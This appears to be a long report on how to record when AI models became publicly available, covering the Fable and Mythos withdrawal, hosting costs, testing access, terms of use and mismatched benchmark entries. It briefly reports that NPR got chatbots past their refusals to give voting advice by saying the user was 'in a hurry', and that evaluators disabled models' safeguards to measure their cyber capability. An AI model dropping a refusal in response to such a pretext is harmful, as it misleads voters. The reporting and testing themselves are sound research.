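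A reader can often narrow down the date of an undated page from its contents. OpenAI's price list includes GPT-6.2, which came out on November 17, and gives a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol that is available until November 30, so OpenAI probably last edited the list between those two dates.

Someone with $20 to spend in a month on a company's best public model would get more from OpenAI than from Anthropic. An API customer would pay the same price per token for either.

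### Previews for approved users

The word "preview" does not show how many people can use a model. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 a preview in Work and Codex, even though every Plus subscriber could select it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

For a restricted preview, the record should include who could apply, who approved them and what the approval covered. Under OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan, for example, the head of a laboratory at a US university can apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for up to a year. Access to GPT-Rosalind, the life-sciences model, requires trusted-access approval, so having a seat does not prove that someone can use the model.

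Approved testers may also use a model in a form that no customer gets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 assessment in which British and American government institutes turned off the system-level safeguards of closed models to measure their full cyber capability. On a test of 41 software vulnerabilities, the strongest closed models took full control of the target program in 20 cases on average. That score shows what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would use them with the safeguards on.

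#### Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations from April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company reported the model had, on its own, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. It was therefore reasonable to claim that spring that AI could find critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, but not that anyone could use AI to find them.

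Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, its first model of the same class for the general public. *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* gives its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Anthropic described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The preview must therefore have cost more than $20 for input and $100 for output, and customers could not get access just by paying.

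The same article says that Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday. Anthropic withdrew the model on Friday, June 12, so it was released no later than June 9. For roughly two months, then, some outside organisations used this class of model while the public could not.

The release of Fable 5 did not necessarily make every capability of Mythos Preview public, because Anthropic had a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, alongside it. A similar split exists today between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose advanced cyber capabilities are restricted. Someone dating the public release of a cyber capability would need evidence about that capability in Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

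### The June 2026 withdrawal

Late on June 12, 2026, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the US Commerce Department had used national-security export controls to bar the company from providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, without a licence.

The order also covered foreign nationals living in the US. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export". Anthropic would therefore have had to know each user's nationality as well as each customer's country. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from other users, so it shut both models down worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries got no notice, and their contracts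 gave them no remedy.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. With such controls already in place, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving Americans, and Fable 5 would then have been available to some people in a city but not to others. That is a good reason to record identity checks separately from the list of supported countries.

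The government reversed the order on June 30. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day that the models no longer needed a licence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic said the same day, in a statement preserved by Willison, that it would begin restoring access "tomorrow", and the models came back on July 1.

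Cyber Security News calls this an 18-day standoff, counting from the order to the letter. Users also had 18 full days without the models, from June 13 to June 30. However, Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June update by the law firm Mayer Brown. According to its title, the Commerce Department authorised release to "specific trusted partners". A few approved organisations may therefore have regained access before the public did.

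Because of the gap in access, Fable 5 had become publicly available by June 20 but was not available on that day. A database with a single release date per model would correctly show that the model had been released by then, but would wrongly imply that the public could still use it. A better record has a start and end date for each period of access.

The public can also lose access to a model without losing all of its capabilities. The order applied to two models, so in June the public would have lacked only those Fable 5 capabilities that no other available model had.

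### Staged releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family to the public on July 9, 2026, after a limited preview noted in both Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Work and GPT-5.6* and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release at the government's request. Fable 5, by contrast, was public first and then withdrawn. In both cases, going by the company's announcement date would, for some days, give the wrong answer about who could use the model.

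GPT-6 Astra went through the same stages much faster. On September 3, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) introduced the model but said it was "not yet generally available". Businesses in OpenAI's Trusted Access Program got it first, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. A day later, it began to reach Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Plus subscribers now have it in Work and Codex, and Pro subscribers also have it in Chat.

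The table counts a hosted model as publicly available if anyone can sign up and use it, whether or not they have to pay.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access | Publicly available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | No |
| June 10 | Claude Fable 5 | Paying customers | Yes |
| June 20 | Claude Fable 5 | Nobody, except perhaps a few approved partners | No |
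| July 2 | Claude Fable 5 | Paying customers again | Yes |
| July 8 | GPT-5.6 | Preview users | No |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | The general public | Yes |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations | No |
| September 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Business customers and $100 or $200 subscribers, as the rollout reached them | Yes |

A different definition of "publicly available" would change some answers. If it meant available for $20 a month or less, GPT-6 Astra would not have qualified on September 4. If it meant available for free, none of the Claude models in the table would have qualified on any date. The definition matters less for GPT-5.6, because free users got the smallest version, Luna, in August, though not the flagship, Sol.

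### Unreleased models and their results

Several important AI results of late 2026 came from models that nobody outside the company that built them could use. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results. Two days later Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model also found the counterexample.

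Anyone can read these papers, and computer proof checkers have confirmed the arguments, but an outside mathematician cannot give the model behind the results another problem. A record of public capabilities should therefore count the model as unreleased. The entry should include the date of the result, the date of publication and what the company said about human help.

The first two dates can differ. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a faster method for a central problem in logic, which refuted a long-standing assumption about how hard that problem is. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 without human input. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 24 days later. The internal model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2 or something stronger. If it was an early version, the public got the capability within a month.

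Publicly available models therefore give only a lower bound on the capabilities that exist. A survey of every model the public could use on October 16 would have missed the one that solved this problem, and a similar survey in the spring would have missed Mythos Preview.

It is much harder to say how far the best internal models are above that minimum. A published proof shows that a model succeeded at least once, but not how many other problems it failed to solve or how much computing time it used. Companies also choose which results to publish. A public model might have found the same proof with the same computing time, so an internal result doesn't show that public models lack the capability.

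The uncertainty is greatest for negative claims. Someone who tests every public model on a task and sees them all fail can say that no publicly available model succeeded under those test conditions. "AI cannot do this yet" is a stronger claim, because it also covers models that only their developers can test.

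## What it takes to run a downloadable model

Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but running them takes at least eight of NVIDIA's newest AI chips, which together rent for about $75 an hour. Some much smaller open-weight models run on a laptop. People who can't run a model themselves can usually pay a company to host it, though results may differ between hosts.

### Memory for the weights

AI chips read a model's weights from memory for every token they produce, so the weights normally have to fit in the chips' own fast memory. The calculation is simple:

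*memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

Developers usually store each parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes (TB). Using fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but makes each parameter less precise, which can make the model's answers worse.

The table compares four open-weight models with one server that has eight NVIDIA B300 chips. Such a server has 2.1 TB of chip memory, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025).

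| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Do the weights fit in one eight-chip server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | Only at 4 bits |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1.49 TB | 744 GB | 372 GB | Yes, at any of these sizes |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | Yes, on a single chip |
| Small version of DeepSeek-R1 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Yes, on a single chip |

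Kimi K3's 16-bit and 8-bit sizes are hypothetical, because Moonshot AI trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and published it in that form. The download is 1.56 TB instead of 1.4 TB partly because the format also stores a shared exponent for each block of parameters, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains. When one user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page suggested that 640 GB of memory would be enough for Kimi K3, another replied that converting the model to 4 bits would not make it smaller, because it is already stored that way.

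A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token runs faster, but it still needs all of them in memory because the next token may use different ones. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Counting only those 104 billion is another common mistake, and it gives 52 GB at 4 bits, far less than the model needs.

Running a model also takes some working memory, mainly for a cache of the text so far. *Beyond Release* suggests adding about 20% for this. Kimi K3 would then need about 1.9 TB (1.56 TB × 1.2), which is close to the server's limit. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind vLLM, one of the main serving programs, also says the model "can barely fit". Eight of the older B200 chips have only about 1.4 TB, so a B200 system needs at least 16. With the same 20% allowance, Qwen3.6 27B needs about 16 GB at 4 bits, so it should run on a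 laptop with 24 GB of memory. The 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 GB.

The 20% rule can underestimate the memory needed for long texts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 405 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and processing a text of the maximum length takes another 123 GB, or 30%.

### Renting the hardware

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median posted price of a B300 at $9.32 an hour in November 2026. Renting eight would cost $74.56 an hour, or about $54,000 for 30 days of continuous use. Prices vary a lot. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an eight-chip B300 server at $112.32 an hour, or about $81,000 for the same period. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an hourly price of $10.85 per chip for late November.

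A posted price does not guarantee that a chip is available. Only 10% of the B300 listings in Sarı's data were confirmed as available, although many of the others may simply not have reported their stock. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also described clusters of chips as hard to rent.

### Resources, usability and usefulness

Hardware is only part of what people need. *Beyond Release*, by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, divides access into three parts, which apply to closed models as well as open-weight ones:

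- **Resources** ("resourcing" in the paper) are the computers, storage and money needed to run a model or pay for its use.
- **Technical usability** covers the interfaces, software and skills that people need to operate the model.
- **Usefulness** ("utility") depends on features such as the languages the model handles, whether it accepts images, and how much text it can take in. The paper treats performance on tasks separately.

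Usability can matter more than whether the weights are public. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves, and far fewer had hosted one. A closed model with a simple app can therefore reach many people who couldn't set up an open-weight model, including people who want to misuse it.

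Kimi K3 was hard to set up even for specialists. Its design broke so many assumptions in existing serving software that the developers of vLLM and SGLang had to write new code before the release. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes this work for SGLang. Without the new code, few people could have used the weights on the day they came out.

The paper applied its framework to two open-weight and two closed models that led a Stanford University ranking in early 2025. The table gives some of the results, with API prices per million tokens.

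| | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | GPT-4 (closed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to run it yourself | 12 H100 | 8 H200 | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Who offers an API | Third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties |
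| Can users train it further? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts images? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum text length, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

Open-weight and closed models looked much alike to someone using an API. The largest difference was DeepSeek's low price, and Llama cost more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though Llama's weights were free. The table doesn't show that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can change an open-weight model as they like, while users can train a closed model further only through a service its developer allows.

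The paper gives DeepSeek V3's size as about 1.3 TB, which looks wrong because the eight H200 chips it recommends have only 1.13 TB of memory between them. The model has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take about 0.67 TB at 8 bits per parameter. The paper's figure is probably the 16-bit size.

### Paying someone else to host the model

Using a paid host is much cheaper than renting the chips, because a host can process many customers' requests at once on the same hardware.

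A user's report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page lets us estimate the difference. The user ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 chips, which would cost about $74 an hour at Sarı's median price. With one request at a time, the system produced 16.8 tokens a second, or about 60,000 an hour, so a million tokens would cost about $1,220. With 54 requests at once, it produced 147 tokens a second in total, and the cost would fall to about $140 per million.

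Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens when it launched the model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At that price, the 16 chips would have to produce about 1,370 tokens a second to cover their rent from output alone, nine times the rate the user measured. Commercial hosts can get closer to that rate with newer chips and larger systems. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for serving Kimi K3.

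Having several companies host a model also helps when its developer runs short of computers. Five days before Kimi K3's weights came out, Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI had stopped selling subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model.

### Why results differ between hosts

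Two hosts can offer a model under the same name but give different results. One may compress the weights more than the other to save memory. Hosts can also set different limits on text length or use different default settings. The serving software may also have faults, especially soon after a release.

The user who ran Kimi K3 on H200 chips measured one such fault in July 2026. Spread over 16 chips, the weights should have taken about 98 GB on each. With SGLang they took 102.75 GB, which left room for about 309,000 tokens of text. With an early version of vLLM they took 130.2 GB, and the program estimated room for only about 22,000 tokens, which the user called unusable. Doubling the number of chips should have halved the memory needed on each, but barely changed it. The user concluded that the software was probably copying a large part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it up.

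Kimi K3 can officially handle about a million tokens. Even the SGLang setup had room for less than a third of that, shared among all its users. A test that required reading a very long document could fail on either setup, even though the weights were the same.

A customer would probably notice a limit like that, but other faults are harder to detect. vLLM's setup guide for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 warns that two mismatched settings on some AMD chips can "corrupt output without an error". It also notes that the model occasionally formats a request for a tool, such as a web search, in a way that the software can't read, and recommends checking the request and trying again. A host or tester who doesn't do this may record a failure when a second attempt would have worked.

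Speed also depends on the setup. On 16 newer chips, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 when a small model drafted several tokens at a time for Kimi K3 to check. The higher speed is 22 times that of the H200 system, which could determine whether the model finishes a task within a time limit.

These differences affect published test results. *How far behind are open models?* explains that some evaluators, including METR and Epoch AI, use third-party hosts that promise not to keep data, to protect their private test questions. If a host's version is slightly faulty, the open-weight model will look weaker than it is. Testing the same model on several hosts can reveal the problem but cannot rule it out.

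### What a long task costs

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of running open-weight and closed models. Each model attempted a long cyberattack on a simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with either of the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. AISI estimated that it would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also open-weight.

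The models got different distances through the attack, so a cheaper run may have achieved less. AISI therefore also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out tasks that only one model could solve reliably.

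The figures use the model developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so it cautions that real costs may vary. One likely reason for variation is the discount for previously processed text, which makes up much of the input in a long task. At Kimi K3's launch prices, 100 million input tokens would cost $300 at the normal rate but $30 at the discounted rate. A host with the same normal price and no discount could charge up to ten times as much for the same run.

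### What to record

Anyone tracking open-weight models should record three separate facts about each one. The table uses Kimi K3 as an example.

| Fact | Details to record | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable | Date and location of the official weights | Yes, on Hugging Face since July 27, 2026 |
| Runnable on consumer hardware | Size in memory, bits per parameter, and the smallest machine that works | No; the 4-bit weights take 1.56 TB and need at least eight B300 chips or similar |
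| Cheap to use through a host | Host, date, price, text limit and any further compression | $3 input and $15 output per million tokens from Moonshot AI at launch in July 2026 |

"Consumer hardware" is ambiguous because a few expensive desktop computers have far more memory than an ordinary laptop, so it is safest to name the machine and how fast it ran the model. "Cheap" is also relative, so the record should give the price. Test results should include the host that ran the model, because a later tester who gets a different score will need to know whether the host changed.

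## What each kind of access lets an outsider test

Which claims an outsider can check about a model depends on how they can access it. Typing questions into an app can show that the model is able to do a task, but measuring how often it succeeds usually requires an API. Studying the model's internal calculations or retraining it freely requires the weights.

| Access | What an outsider can test | Main limits |
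|---|---|---|
| App or website | Whether the model can do a task, and what ordinary users see | Few trials, and little control over version and settings |
| API | Success rates over thousands of runs | The developer can change or retire the model |
| API that shows reasoning or token probabilities | Some of how the model reached an answer, and how likely it was to give it | The developer decides how much to show |
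| API with fine-tuning | The effect of some further training | Limits on the data and methods |
| Open weights | Any change to the model, its internal calculations, and the same model again years later | Hardware and skill, and often no training data |
| Weights, training data and training code | How the data shaped the model's behaviour | The cost of repeating the training |

### Apps and APIs

A few prompts typed by hand are enough to show that a chatbot can do something. Before the US elections of November 2026, the broadcaster NPR tested whether five chatbots would tell voters whom to vote for (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", according to a summary of the story (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate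 Lists Before Midterms*). After two or three prompts, all but Google's Gemini listed candidates to consider.

The test showed that users could get around the chatbots' rules, but not how often real voters do. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for advice on how to vote appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week in September. Outsiders can't check that figure because only Anthropic has the conversations.

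Success rates need many more trials. For a model that succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the usual 95% margin of error is:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

If a model succeeds half the time, 20 trials by hand give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 1,000 trials through an API, the margin falls to about 3 points.

An API also gives the tester more control than a chat website does. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a group that tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could help professional mathematicians. The group couldn't yet use GPT-4 through an API, so it used the ChatGPT website. There it couldn't find out which version of the model was answering or set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

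### Visible reasoning and token probabilities

Some hosted models show the text they write while working through a problem. A tester reading it can see, for example, that a model found the answer to a test question on a web page. The text may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer, and some developers hide it or show only a summary.

Token probabilities show how likely a model was to produce different endings to a sentence, including ones it didn't write. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unusual ending but physically possible, while "water" is impossible. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its most probable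 ending is something else, such as "clothes". A tester who sees only the most probable ending can't make this comparison.

The tester could instead ask the model which ending makes more sense, but this also tests the ability to answer questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models could therefore look better than most open-weight models for reasons unrelated to what the tester wanted to measure.

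Some APIs give the probability of the text the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives probabilities for words the tester chooses. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate these probabilities for any text.

### What researchers do with open weights

The best evidence on how researchers use this access comes from a study by Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), that were popular on Hugging Face and had performed well on its leaderboard. They then searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named these models in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family.

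That gave 557 papers, 258 of which used a model in a way that required its weights. (The numbers are 516 and 242 if papers that appear under more than one family are counted only once.) The researchers recorded a use only if they found a passage in the paper that showed it.

| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training a model further for a particular task or field | 67% | Partly |
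| Examination | Studying a model's parameters and internal processes | 27% | Partly |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or less precise so that it runs more cheaply | 27% | No |
| Modification | Other changes, such as letting a model read longer texts | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge with large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of models | 8% | No |
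| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on particular chips or devices | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

For comparison, the researchers reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models. Of these, 129 used the models, always by prompting. None fine-tuned them, although some APIs allowed it. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned closed models, all from the GPT-3 family.

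The limits of OpenAI's fine-tuning service help explain why so few papers used it. A customer could upload at most 512 megabytes of training data and adjust a handful of settings. The service reported a few standard measures of training progress, but nobody outside OpenAI could see what had changed inside the model or try a new training method. For most of the papers that fine-tuned open-weight models, the same work would have been impossible through this service.

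The table shows that a large body of published research depended on weights, but not how common these uses are among everyone who works with open-weight models. The researchers excluded papers that only prompted such models, because prompting doesn't require the weights, so the true share of fine-tuning is probably lower than 67%. The sample also favours much-cited papers and ends in 2024.

Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. A published score for an open-weight model can therefore understate what it could do after further training. Weights also help testers look for weaknesses. In another study, researchers used a model's internal calculations to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time.

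### The case against comparing closed models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most scientific work that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behaviour. They give three reasons.

A model can change while keeping its name. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60%. Those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. According to the paper, a developer could reduce this problem by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available for a reasonable time, but no known developer does both and offers credible assurances.

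A hosted service contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions, search the web, use a calculator or filter the answers. If the service does well at arithmetic, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the model or the calculator produced the answers. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what customers can do with the service.

The third reason is missing information, such as the probabilities in the pillow example. A tester who has only text must also find a way to grade it. Exact matching marks some correct answers wrong because they are worded differently, and using a second model as a judge adds that model's errors.

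With open weights, a tester can keep a copy and run the same model years later, though results can still differ slightly with the hardware, software and compression, as they do between hosts. The tester can also run the model without the rest of the service. But the weights don't show whether the training data included the test questions, which can inflate a score.

#### The reply that only closed models show the frontier

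Researchers who want to study the most capable models often have to use closed ones. Miller and colleagues give this as a reason why some researchers prefer closed models, and write that the state-of-the-art models have been closed since GPT-2. This reason still applied in December 2026, when Raschka's ranking put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed models. A survey that excluded closed models would miss any capabilities that first appeared in those months.

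Michaelov and colleagues answer that readers shouldn't accept claims of a closed model's superiority without evidence that the tester dealt with the problems above. They also say that reported performance alone is generally not enough reason to choose a closed model for a study. However, they accept closed models for two purposes that matter a lot in capability tracking: proving, through a high score, that some system can do a task, and producing a solution, such as a mathematical proof, that others can check without knowing anything about the model.

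Their argument therefore applies more to explanations than to dated records. An outsider who reports that "In November 2026, the hosted service Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on this test" only has to describe the service and the settings carefully. Claiming that "Fable 5.2 scored higher because Anthropic trained it better" requires much more evidence, since the tools, the hidden instructions or the test questions might account for the difference. Comparisons between two hosted services fall in between, because they can show which product did better on a certain day if both had similar tools and computing time.

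### What the terms of use allow

A developer may forbid a test that an outsider is able to run. Users of a closed model must follow the developer's terms, and the developer can see what they do. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer still has to follow the licence, but the developer can't watch the test or stop it.

Developers often forbid customers to use a model's output to build a rival, and Meta put a similar condition in its licence for Llama 2. Such rules can affect non-commercial research. Miller and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a dataset of more than a million ratings and comments that researchers collected from GPT-4 to help train other models. Whether a university could lawfully do this with a current closed model depends on how the model's developer defines competition.

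Some software contracts also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. A tester should look for such a rule before starting, in both the business and consumer terms, because a company may have different rules for its API and its app.

Security research carries the greatest risk for the tester. Testing a safeguard means trying to get past it, which can look just like an attack to the developer. A rule against bypassing safeguards may prohibit both. The developer can close the tester's account, which ends the study and prevents the tester from confirming the results later. Testers may therefore avoid the most useful experiments even if no company has ever threatened to sue.

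Some researchers have proposed legal and technical "safe harbours" for good-faith testers. A legal safe harbour would commit developers not to sue testers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. A technical safe harbour would protect those testers' accounts from suspension, or at least give them a fair appeal. The technical protection matters more in practice for most academics, who need continued access to do their work.

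The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a good-faith tester. The company could favour people it has ties to if it makes the decision, but letting anyone claim the status would include criminals who want help with a cyberattack. An independent body could approve testers in advance, but that would take time and might exclude people without the support of a university or employer.

Terms change, so a record of a test should include a dated copy of the terms that applied. Otherwise, if nobody published a certain kind of result, a later reader can't tell whether the model couldn't produce it or the terms discouraged people from trying.

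### When the tested system is not the public one

A score can be accurate even if the public can't use the system that was tested. In two well-known cases from 2025, a company published or submitted results for a version that differed from its public release. In a third case, from 2026, the company said outside testers had used the wrong interface.

#### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and said it could answer 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released model and published its results on April 18, 2025. The title of *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) suggests that the score was about 10%.

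The two tests may have used different problems. In a statement reported by BusinessGhana, Epoch AI contrasted an earlier set of 180 problems with a later set of 290. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap in scores. A score of 25% on the earlier set would mean 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 of those problems and o3 failed all 110 new ones, those 45 answers would still give it a score of 16%.

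The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production version more for speed and real-world use than the version it showed in December.

OpenAI's 25% may well have been correct for the December system, and it was evidence that such a system existed. But the public could not use that system in December, and the one released in April was weaker. A capability record should have had separate entries for the announcement and the release.

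Outsiders had little chance to check the original claim, because Epoch AI keeps all but a few of the problems private so that developers can't train on them. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. This is a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's own test of the released model, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access.

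#### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by asking users to choose between answers from two models. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", that was different from the one people could download.

In a statement preserved by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that others could see what had happened. The Decoder (2025) reported that the customized model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

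Meta told reporters it was experimenting with different versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". But Meta had not said that the results didn't apply to the free download. LMArena said it was changing its rules in response and published an updated policy in May (LMArena, 2025).

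The mistake was easier to correct than in o3's case because the weights were public, so LMArena and anyone else with the hardware could run the downloadable model themselves. A reader's best clue was the entry's full name, which news reports and charts tend to shorten.

#### The 2026 election test

Before the November 2026 midterms, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI services tested on common voter questions. Its report covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to Gardner's (2026) announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers copied the questions word for word from popular Google searches.

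In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic told NPR the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. It also reports the nonprofit's reply that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

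Anthropic's objection is plausible. The company had recently changed the default instructions Claude gets on its website to improve its answers to requests for voting advice, and a customer who uses the API wouldn't automatically get those instructions. Web search might also make a difference, because a tester who uses an API may have to turn it on separately. In Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

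But the objection is only a reason to think the results might differ. The nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence that they didn't, although it was internal, so outsiders would need the questions and answers to check it. A good comparison would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and record the model and whether search was on. If Claude were wrong one time in three through the API and one in five on the website, about 170 answers from each would be enough to give a tester a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

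Companies raised the same objection in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called an earlier election test "meaningless" because it didn't match what people normally experience with a chatbot. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Google also expected its consumer chatbot to best reflect its work on accuracy. Anthropic said at the time that it would add its election safeguards to its chatbot first and hoped to add them to the API later.

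Businesses build their own products on these APIs, so an API test also provides evidence about what some members of the public get. But it shouldn't be recorded as a test of the app.

### Privileged testers

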